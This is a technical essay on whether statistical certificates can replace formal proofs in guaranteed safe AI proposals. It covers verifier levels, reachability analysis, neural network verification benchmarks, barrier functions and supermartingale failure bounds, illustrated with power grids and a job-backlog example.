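# Can statistical certificates stand in for proofs in provably safe AI proposals?

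## What a safety guarantee consists of in these proposals

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee before anyone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, named the family and described the structure its members share. The paper first criticises current testing. Developers of large AI models look for dangerous behaviour mainly by trying to provoke it (red-teaming), but failing to find such behaviour does not show that it is absent. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants, by contrast, want a figure for how often something will go badly wrong and an argument that supports the figure.

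The hard part is obtaining the figure. A mathematical proof is the best source, but proofs about large learned systems are hard to obtain, and researchers have proposed several statistical substitutes. Judging a substitute requires knowing what the guarantee was originally supposed to be, and the founding paper is less definite about this than its title suggests.

### World model, specification, verifier

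The guarantee has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. A safety specification is a mathematical statement, in terms of that model, of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification relative to the model. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, but most of what people mean by safety concerns the effects of those outputs on the environment.

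PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project trains AI agents to help control a power grid by coordinating car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. The group says industry does not adopt the learning method because it lacks safety guarantees. What would a guarantee for such a controller contain?

The specification could require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, the statutory limits in Great Britain. Even this simple rule involves a choice of limits, because the national system operator uses several. Dyke's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* describes the statutory band, a lower floor of 49.2 Hz after a credible loss such as the disconnection of a generator, and an internal guideline of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz for routine conditions. In the June 2026 heatwave, the frequency ranged from 49.66 to 50.23 Hz, which was within the statutory limits but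 outside the internal guideline.

Engineers can use the grid's own equations as the world model. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) uses differential equations for how generators and their controllers change over time, and algebraic equations for the balance of power at every node of the network. Loads and renewable output enter as disturbances that can vary in any way within stated limits. The verifier uses reachability analysis. It starts from all the states the grid may be in, computes a set containing every state the grid could reach next under any permitted disturbance, and repeats. The computed set is deliberately too large, so if it never includes a forbidden frequency or voltage, no behaviour of the model reaches one. This is a much stronger check than most grid engineers perform at present, which is to simulate a handful of contingencies and inspect the curves.

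*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes how the components would work together on a power grid. Domain experts turn requirements, such as a voltage floor or a minimum duration of backup power, into equations. An AI system then proposes a controller, along with a mathematical argument that the controller meets those requirements. A separate proof-checker examines this certificate before anyone deploys the controller, and operators afterwards monitor whether the real grid still behaves as the model assumes. A certificate here is an object that supports a safety claim and that can be checked independently of the process that found it, so the people who receive it need not trust the AI system that produced it.

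Dalrymple and colleagues formalize the same structure in an appendix. The AI system is a policy π, which chooses actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set instead of a single distribution lets the model leave open things nobody can assign odds to, such as a particular person's behaviour. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result is in a permissible range. For the grid, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that the frequency leaves its band within a year, and the permissible range could be anything below 1 in 10,000, a yearly figure for dangerous failure that Dalrymple borrows from nuclear power.

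### Proof certificates and "other comparable assurance"

In the paper's abstract, the verifier provides an "auditable proof certificate" that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Definition 3.1 is broader and has three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, meaning it should allow every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee, which can be a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance".

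The text around the definition ranks these forms from most to least preferred. The best is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, for all inputs, followed by a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. If nobody can find a proof or formally define the undesirable behaviour, an estimate of such a limit is acceptable, provided that it converges with more computing time. The appendix also allows the verifier to be an algorithm that draws random numbers, or one that never finishes and keeps issuing better estimates. The formal definition does not require the verifier's answer to be true at any given moment.

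So a developer could meet the definition without the kind of certificate that the abstract describes. The paper does set a stricter standard elsewhere, in a scale of verifiers.

### Eleven levels of verifier

The scale runs from level 0 to level 10, and world models and specifications have their own scales. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 rely on testing. Level 1 consists of ad hoc trials, and level 2 uses a standard set of tests that lets auditors compare systems. At level 3, software randomly fills in test templates. Levels 4 and 5 use fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly alters its inputs to try to cause a failure. The fuzzer at level 4 monitors only the system's responses. At level 5 it also monitors internal states and tries to push them into unusual configurations. A clean result at any level from 1 to 5 means that a particular search found no failures.

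At levels 6 and 7, the search is proved to have asymptotic coverage, meaning that it would reach every possible input if it ran forever. Level 7 also uses the methods of level 5 to search the most worrying regions first. This is a sensible use of computing time, but the theorem still concerns an infinite run. If an engineer stops the search after a week, the theorem gives no figure for what remains unexplored.

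Level 8 supplies such a figure through a formula for how much of the space of possible states the search has covered so far. The figure's usefulness depends on the unit of measurement. If the search has covered 99.9% of the space by volume and found no fault, all the faults could still lie in the remaining 0.1%, and the grid could be in those states during every heatwave. If the 99.9% is instead a share of probability under the world model, the chance of failure under that model is at most 0.1%, and the engineer has something close to level 9.

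Level 9 is a sound probability bound, which is a proved statement that the probability of failure in the world model is at most a given number. Logicians call a method sound if it never yields a false conclusion when its stated assumptions hold. A sound verifier may still fail to certify a safe system, or give a bound far above the true probability. A bound too loose to be useful, such as "the chance of failure is at most 100%", is called vacuous, and much of the work in this field goes into finding sound bounds that are not vacuous. A formal proof that failure has probability 0 also belongs at level 9, as the extreme case.

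Level 10 adds that the proof must be short enough for people to understand and check. This makes the claim easier to trust but doesn't make it stronger. The authors think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could follow, and people then need to understand only that program.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. That rules out levels 6 and 7, which offer the asymptotic guarantees that Definition 3.1 allows. Their paper therefore contains three different thresholds, so a critic and a defender can each quote it accurately while talking about different things. Developers of safety-critical systems should be held to the level 8 threshold, because below it no finite amount of work yields a figure that anyone has reason to believe.

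### Four claims that can carry the same number

Much of the confusion about guarantees comes from sentences that look alike but mean very different things. Four of them recur in this literature, and a grid controller can illustrate each.

1. No failure is possible in the model. *In the modelled grid, no permitted disturbance takes the frequency below 49.5 Hz.*
2. The probability of failure in the model is provably at most p. *In the modelled grid, there is a proof that the frequency falls below 49.5 Hz in a given year with probability at most 1 in 10,000.*
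3. Samples support a failure rate of at most ε, with confidence 1−β. *After 5,000 simulated days, drawn independently at random and free of violations, the chance of a violation on such a day is at most 0.1%, with confidence 99%.*
4. An estimate says p, without a guarantee. *A forecasting model puts the chance of a violation next year at about 1 in 10,000.*

A statistical certificate is a claim inferred from samples. Its violation level ε is the highest probability of violation the claim allows, and β is the chance that the sampling procedure yields a false claim. A sound probability bound and a statistical certificate may give the same percentage, but they can be wrong for different reasons. If the model is right and the proof is correct, the true probability cannot exceed a sound bound. A statistical certificate can be false even when the model is right and the engineers have made no mistake,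 because the random sample happened to miss the bad days. It also applies only to days drawn from the distribution that the engineers specified. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this limit with a self-driving car. A million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that inference may no longer hold if human drivers begin to treat such cars more aggressively.

None of the eleven levels exactly describes a statistical certificate. It resembles level 8 in that a finite amount of work produces a stated figure, but it falls short of level 9 because of β. Readers can't tell these claims apart by their vocabulary. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), a paper on power systems, uses "verification" to mean drawing a set of samples and finding no counterexample among them. After a further check on a much larger set, it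 calls the learned stability condition "almost certainly valid". Finding no counterexample can support a statistical certificate once someone has fixed the distribution, ε and β, but it cannot support the claim that no failure is possible.

The differences are easier to see in a system much smaller than a grid, such as a backlog of jobs. At each step, the backlog rises by 1 with probability 1/3 or falls by 1 with probability 2/3, regardless of what happened before. These two probabilities are the whole world model. The backlog starts at 0 and can go below 0, which represents work done in advance. The specification concerns only whether the backlog ever reaches 20, which would make the system unsafe.

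No proof can rule out failure here, because twenty rises in a row would cause it. The probability of that sequence is (1/3)^20, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. The true chance of ever reaching 20 must be higher, since many less direct routes also lead there, but it is probably small because the backlog shrinks by a third of a job per step on average. A sound probability bound would give a proved upper limit on that chance. A tester could instead simulate many runs and count those that reach 20, but would have to decide when to abandon the others, because the specification sets no time limit. Someone who looked at the downward drift and said "one in a million, perhaps" would be giving an estimate.

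### Dickson's objection and Ammann's reply

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that engineers who use formal models to predict how a bridge or a drone will behave get estimates rather than proofs. Dickson would find safety researchers' claims much more reasonable if they were asking only for "very rough estimates of tolerances or failure rates". On Dickson's reading, however, advocates mostly believe that they can obtain proofs that guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Dickson also doubted that anything less would satisfy them, because learning that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

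Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates is a "false dichotomy". Ammann distinguishes three types of proof. A boolean proof settles whether a statement is true, such as that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. A proof of a sound bound establishes a limit, such as at most a 1% chance that a subsystem's temperature will exceed 15°C during its operation. A proof of convergence shows that a computation would reach a correct limit if it ran long enough, and until then the computation gives its current best estimate.

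Ammann is right on the point of logic, as the backlog example shows. Failure is possible there, so a promise of 0% would be false, but the chance of failure is a definite number that a proof can cap. However, Dalrymple and colleagues do aim to prove impossibility in one of their near-term goals, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", so Dickson did not invent that ambition.

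With the third type, Ammann also concedes more to Dickson than the reply suggests. Ammann grants that one cannot trust the computation's figure while it is still running, because the search may have missed a whole region of failures. A user who has to decide today therefore has only an estimate and a theorem about the computation's long-run behavior. The sound bound is a counterexample to the dichotomy, and the statistical certificate, which Ammann's list leaves out, is a weaker one.

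The remaining, practical half of the objection is whether anyone can prove useful bounds for the systems people worry about. One reader, who had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted, replied beneath Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration project. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, treats formal verification as the special case of quantitative assurance that gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. It adds that the models and methods of the time could not provide strong assurance about how the most capable systems would behave.

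Albustami and colleagues certified a controlled power grid on two standard test networks, for equations that describe its behaviour between switching events. A grid controlled by a large neural network is harder to certify. By May 2026 Ammann was directing Safeguarded AI, a research programme on mathematical assurance for AI at the British funding agency ARIA. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and proposed that AI systems learn certificates that a small, trusted program can check.

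## Why exact verification becomes infeasible as systems grow

The backlog of jobs is a single number, so a program can examine every level that matters, but most systems take many numbers to describe. A system of n switches, each on or off, has 2^n states. Ten switches give 1,024 states, and 300 give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers who check circuits and software by exploring their states call this growth the state explosion.

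Continuous quantities such as frequency or temperature take infinitely many values, so an engineer who wants to check them one by one first has to lay a grid over them. With 100 points per axis, the work grows like this:

| Dimensions | Grid cells | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 10 microseconds |
| 6 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10^24 | 32 million years |

This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and faster hardware helps little. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only one and a half more dimensions. Even a small power network can have twelve dimensions, because in the usual equations each generator contributes at least a rotor angle and a speed, so six generators contribute at least twelve before any car chargers are included. Even a completed grid check proves nothing about the states between grid points unless the engineer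 can also bound how much the system's behaviour changes from one point to the next.

### Computing where failure is still avoidable

A system's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a crash. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the set of states from which failure is avoidable.

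The method starts from a margin ℓ(x), which is positive if the state x is safe and negative if it is a failure. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. The method then computes a value V(x), which is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances act as badly as possible. Failure is avoidable exactly where V(x) is at least 0. If f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance d, then V satisfies

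min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) } = 0.

This means that either the present moment is the worst one, so V equals ℓ, or the best control against the worst disturbance keeps V constant. For a car at distance s from the wall and speed v, V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, s − v²/10. The car above that cannot stop in time has V = −10. Full braking keeps V constant because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate.

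Few systems have such a neat formula. A grid-based solver stores V at every grid point and begins with V = ℓ. It works backwards in time, lowering the value of any point from which even the best control leads somewhere worse, until the values stop changing. The solver must keep the whole grid in memory throughout. With 100 points per axis and four bytes per value, five dimensions take 40 gigabytes and six take 4 terabytes, which is why these solvers are limited to about five or six dimensions. Some researchers train a neural network as the certificate instead of filling in a grid, but *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes checking the trained network as the main computational bottleneck.

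### Why neural networks are hard to verify

The most common neuron in neural network verification research, the ReLU, outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. So each neuron has two modes, on and off. Fixing the mode of every neuron makes the network a linear function, which is easy to check, but k neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of modes.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete (described in Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. The annual competition for verification tools now includes test problems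 of this kind, in which a puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Such a translation can work as follows. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one such neuron per clause counts the false clauses. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. To exclude them, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and these results are added into a second total. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals 0.

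Anyone with a fast method for verifying every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, along with every other problem in the class called NP. That would prove that P equals NP, which nearly all computer scientists expect to be false. However, the theorem concerns the worst case. Many networks are much easier to verify, and practical tools exploit this.

### Bounds and branches on a two-neuron network

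For example, a network might have one input x between −2 and 2, two neurons A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 1), and the output y = A − 2B. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls to 0 at x = 2. If the specification requires that y never exceed 1.2, the network satisfies it, but a verifier has to prove this for infinitely many inputs.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, passes ranges through the network. A lies between 0 and 2 and B lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose, because it pairs the largest A with the smallest B, which no single x produces together.

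Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on x. Over this range, A is at most x/2 + 1, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph, and B is at least λ(x − 1) for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Hence y ≤ x/2 + 1 − 2λ(x − 1). Setting λ = ¼ cancels the terms in x and gives y ≤ 1.5. This is the lowest bound any choice of λ gives, and it is still above 1.2.

So the verifier branches on whether A is on or off. If x is negative, both neurons are off and y = 0. If x is 0 or more, A is exactly x, so y ≤ x − 2λ(x − 1). Setting λ = ½ gives y ≤ 1. Since y is below 1.2 in both branches, the proof is complete.

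Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure on larger networks. The tool computes bounds, discards every branch that the bounds settle, and splits each of the others on another neuron, until no branch remains, it finds a real violation, or time runs out. In the worst case the number of branches doubles with every neuron it splits, so the method depends on tight bounds, and bounds get looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured what happens when intervals replace linear bounds in parts of a network. The final bounds hardly changed in a shallow network, but in the deepest one they were off by more than 700. The replacement was part of an attempt to spread the work over two graphics processors, because the standard tools need their matrices to fit on one. It halved peak memory, which is a small reduction for a problem that grows exponentially.

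### What the tools could handle in 2026

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The results for July 2026 list thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching as in the example above. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. The problems vary a great deal:

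| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice over a range of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Grid limits roughly hold near a known load | 68 of 69 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same label across a box of paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
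| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after slight pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after slight pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

Verification has become much faster. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, checking a property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

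Parameter count does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons in a known mode. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds approximate such products poorly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. No competitor could contradict these results, because the people who set the problems had removed most of the images with known violations.

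Even in the benchmark of networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. For one wide network, it timed out on 14%. Training for verifiability also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the networks trained to withstand the larger pixel changes labelled only about 57% of images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%.

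Frontier models are far outside this range. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes. A proof about VGG-16 covers small changes to one photograph and a single pass through the network. A claim that a language model never helps anyone build a weapon would cover every possible conversation, with each word the model writes feeding into the next step, and nobody has managed to write that claim as a formula. The proofs for the sentence classifier in the table don't solve this problem, because they cover only a small network that receives 30 numbers from a separate language model.

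### Language models since the Singapore Consensus

In June 2025, Song and colleagues judged in the Singapore Consensus that strong assurance about the most capable systems was out of reach. Verification researchers have since turned to language models, but their results cover small models, and usually only parts of them.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose small version has 124 million parameters. They certify that parts of the model keep attending to the same word when the numbers that represent the input shift slightly. By their calibration, typical shifts are 3–7% of the way to the nearest other word, so the certificate never covers an actual change of wording. They prove the result for the first layer, but for results that span several layers they estimate an approximation error from samples and multiply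 it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their certified results sound, but a bound that rests on a sampled estimate is not a proof, though they do provide a looser formula that would make the bound sound. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, their method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input, while an extensive search found no counterexample in about 91% of cases.

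Ladner and Althoff wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They studied the simpler networks that researchers train as readable stand-ins for a layer of a language model. For one layer at a time, they proved limits on how far the stand-in can deviate from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They could not carry the set of possible inputs through all the earlier layers, so they built each layer's input set around samples. The proof is sound for that set, but they did not prove that the set contains everything the earlier layers can produce. The Singapore judgment therefore still holds, even for models much smaller than those it addressed.

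### Abstraction, symmetry and contracts

Engineers verify systems with astronomically many states all the time, because they rarely need to visit the states individually.

The most common way to avoid this is abstraction, which replaces the system with a simpler over-approximation. The reachability analysis that Albustami and colleagues applied to power networks does this by tracking one enclosing set instead of individual states. Abstraction fails when the simpler model allows too much behavior that the real system would not show. If a traffic model lets other drivers do anything, some of them will swerve into the car, and no controller can be proved safe. The engineer then has to restore detail, which increases the number of states again. Ladner and Althoff found the same problem in language models, where sets that enclose the effect of the attention layers often become too large to be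 useful.

Symmetry reduces the number of states to check when parts are interchangeable. For 1,000 identical chargers that are on or off, only the number switched on matters, so 2^1000 states shrink to 1,001. Symmetry is less helpful when the parts can differ in more ways. If each car's battery can be at any of ten levels, counting the cars at each level still leaves about 3 × 10^21 states. Symmetry doesn't help with chargers in places where the same demand affects voltage differently, because those chargers are not interchangeable.

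Composition, which means checking a system's components separately, can remove the exponential growth. Suppose a twelve-dimensional system splits into two six-dimensional halves. Checking them separately involves 2 × 10^12 cells and takes about half an hour instead of 32 million years. Because the halves interact, each needs an assume-guarantee contract, which is a guarantee about the component's behavior that holds as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption. A district's controller might keep demand below 50 megawatts as long as the voltage at its substation stays within limits, while the transmission network keeps the voltage within limits as long as no district exceeds 50 megawatts. Although each contract relies on the other, the reasoning is valid if both hold at the start and each guarantee for the next moment depends only on what the other side has done up to now, because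 then neither side can be the first to fail.

Contracts break down when the parts are tightly coupled. The limits must then be wide, so each part must withstand combinations of disturbances that its neighbours would never produce, and the check can fail even though the whole system is safe. Some faults also arise only from interactions between parts, such as slow oscillations in which the generators of one region swing against those of another.

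Power engineers can at least design the boundaries between components, but training a neural network produces no such boundaries. Ladner and Althoff propose to treat each block of a language model as a component and to check that every output of one block falls within the inputs assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed set was about five times too small. Enlarging it would widen that block's outputs, which would then exceed the inputs assumed for the next block. Retraining seems more promising because it cut the proved deviation of one stand-in network by about 90%, but a developer would have to do something similar to the language model itself without reducing its performance.

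### What AI theorem proving changes

All this assumes that people or fairly simple programs search for the proofs. AI models have made it much easier to find a short proof if one exists. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, and translated the proof into the proof-checking language Lean a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

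For systems with structure, contracts and abstractions used to require scarce experts, but an AI system can now propose thousands of them for a checker to accept or reject. A clever argument can also replace an enormous search. For example, a counting argument shows in one line that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that a standard form of case-by-case reasoning needs exponentially many steps to show the same thing.

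A black-box network may have no simple structure for a proof to use. The local smoothing conjecture takes a few lines to state, whereas a statement about a trained network includes every weight, and training does not optimise the weights to be easy to explain. Complexity theory makes the worry more precise. A violation always has a short proof, namely the input that causes it, but safety need not have one. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most experts doubt, any proof format that a computer can check quickly will leave some safe ReLU networks without a proof of manageable length.

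The theorem does not identify those networks, and frontier models might turn out to be more regular than the worst case, but someone would still have to discover the regularity before a prover could use it. The early evidence on AI and verification tools is consistent with this. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164. AI made a first-rate verifier easy to build, but Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it left 27 of 60 problems open on the benchmark of networks trained to be verifiable.

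A more ordinary obstacle is that the property is often false. Of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifier, 662 had violations, even though its creators had trained it to resist them. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. When a property is false, a prover can at best produce a counterexample. The developer then has to retrain the network, weaken the specification, or have the AI write a conventional program whose structure keeps the proof short.

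## Certificates represented by neural networks

An engineer can prove how a system will behave over years by reasoning about single steps. The proof uses a function, called a certificate, that gives every state a number, and shows that no step moves this number in the wrong direction. By induction, the result then holds for all later steps and all possible trajectories. People write certificates by hand for simple systems, but researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates for complicated ones. Whether the result is still a proof depends on how they check the network.

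### One function in place of every trajectory

The oldest example is the Lyapunov function, which the Russian mathematician Lyapunov introduced in the 1890s to study stability. It has its lowest value only at an equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory that starts nearby, so the system must move towards the equilibrium. If a thermostat halves a room's deviation from 20°C every hour, the square of the deviation is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its value every hour. Computer scientists use a similar method to prove that programs stop. A ranking function assigns each program state a non-negative whole number that decreases at each step. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the common pattern as a rule that a function must obey at every step, plus a function that obeys it.

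Safety calls for a barrier function B, which is negative in every failure state. The system starts where B is at least 0, and the rule has to ensure that B never becomes negative. If the state changes at the rate f(x, u) under the control u, a common form of the rule is

max_u ∇B(x)·f(x, u) + αB(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. Where B is large, it may fall. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as B approaches 0, and at 0 some control must be able to stop the fall altogether.

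For the car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the exact boundary of safety was where s − v²/10, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, equals zero. That expression is a valid barrier function, but so is B = s − v²/8. Under full braking, this B changes at the rate −v + 5v/4 = v/4, which is never negative. At 20 metres per second it requires 50 metres of road, although the car can stop in 40. Using B therefore rules out some safe states but never accepts an unsafe one. A Hamilton–Jacobi solver has to compute the true boundary, but a barrier function only has to stay on the safe side of it, which makes the search much easier.

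Because the rule takes the maximum over u, it establishes only that a safe action exists, and an AI controller might still choose an unsafe one. Engineers therefore add a safety filter, a small program that replaces any action that would break the rule. The controller can then be as large and opaque as its developer likes, because the proof concerns only the car and the filter.

### From an average to a bound on failure

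In a system with random disturbances, hardly any useful quantity goes down at every step, so the rule has to concern averages. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare several certificates of this type. For plain safety, three conditions on a function V are enough:

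- V(x) is at least 0 in every state.
- V(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every safe state x, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x).

If all three hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most V(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.

The bound comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 result about gambling. If a gambler starts with £1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding £c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching £c, and let q be the chance of having stopped within n rounds. The expected wealth after n rounds is at least £cq, because wealth is never negative, and at most £1, because no game was favourable. So q is at most 1/c for every n, and the same bound holds for unlimited play. In a safety certificate, V takes the place of the gambler's wealth. It starts at V(x₀)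 and has to reach 1 for the system to fail, so the chance of failure is at most V(x₀).

For the backlog of jobs, a suitable function is V(x) = 2^(x−20). A rise (probability 1/3) doubles V and a fall (probability 2/3) halves it, so the expected next value is

(1/3)·2V(x) + (2/3)·½V(x) = V(x).

V is never negative, and it equals 1 at the unsafe level of 20. The chance of ever reaching 20 from 0 is therefore at most V(0) = 2^−20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Enumerating only the first 100 steps would mean following 2^100 trajectories, whereas the line of algebra covers infinitely many states and unlimited time, provided the two probabilities are right.

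The bound is also the exact probability of failure. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the formula in an example about a casino that lends to its customers. A gambler in debt wins each $1 bet with probability (1−ε)/2 and clears a debt of w dollars with probability ((1−ε)/(1+ε))^w. The backlog problem is the same calculation with ε = 1/3 and a debt of $20, where a win corresponds to a rise in the backlog and clearing the debt corresponds to failure. The probability of failure is therefore 2^−20, about 3,300 times the probability of twenty rises in a row.

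Other functions of the same shape show what happens when a certificate is not quite right:

| Candidate | Expected next value | Valid? | Failure bound from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5^(x−20) | 0.944 × V(x) | Yes | 1 in 3,325 |
| 1.9^(x−20) | 0.984 × V(x) | Yes | 1 in 376,000 |
| 2^(x−20) | V(x) | Yes | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 2.1^(x−20) | 1.017 × V(x) | No | 1 in 2.8 million, which is false |

A cautious certificate gives a true but weaker bound, but one that breaks the rule by less than 2% gives a bound that is off by more than a factor of two.

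### When a certificate exists

For safety, a perfect certificate always exists in principle, because the failure probability itself, as a function of the starting state, meets all three conditions. But knowing this is little help if you can't write the function down. For more complicated specifications, it was unclear until recently whether certificates even exist. In May 2026, Abate and Ichtchenko proved an existence result for ω-regular properties, which describe patterns over an endless run, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". If such a property holds with probability 1 in a system with countably many states, then supermartingale certificates for it exist. If it holds with a lower probability, there are certificates whose bounds are arbitrarily close to that probability.

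The theorem about certificates applies to systems with countably many states, such as the backlog. It does not yet extend to systems like a power grid, whose frequency varies continuously. The theorem also sets no limit on how complicated the certificate function may have to be.

A second limit concerns time. Cao and colleagues point out that if Gaussian noise disturbs a system at every step and the safe region is bounded, the system will eventually leave that region with probability 1, so the only true bound on failure over unlimited time is 100%. Engineers usually want a figure for a fixed period, and they can get one by letting the expected value of V rise by up to a small amount c per step. The gambling argument then gives a failure bound of V(x₀) + cN over N steps. For a grid controller that acts once a second, a year has about 31.5 million steps, so a yearly target of 1 in 10,000 requires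 c to be below about 3 × 10^−12. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, cannot resolve a difference that small even when V is around 1 in 10,000.

### The learner–verifier loop

For most systems, nobody can guess a formula like 2^(x−20), so researchers search for one automatically. The standard procedure uses two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a neural network on sampled states, penalizing it for each sample where it breaks the rule. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where the network breaks the rule. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

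The backlog example shows why the verifier is necessary. Suppose the learner tries functions of the form a^(x−20) and estimates the expected next value by averaging 100 simulated random steps from a state. With a = 2.1, the true expected value is 1.7% above the present value, so the candidate is invalid, but the average falls below the present value in more than 40% of such experiments. A learner that relied only on these estimates could easily accept a = 2.1 and report a failure bound of 1 in 2.8 million. A verifier that computes the exact ratio of the two values, (1/3)·2.1 + (2/3)/2.1 ≈ 1.017, rejects the candidate.

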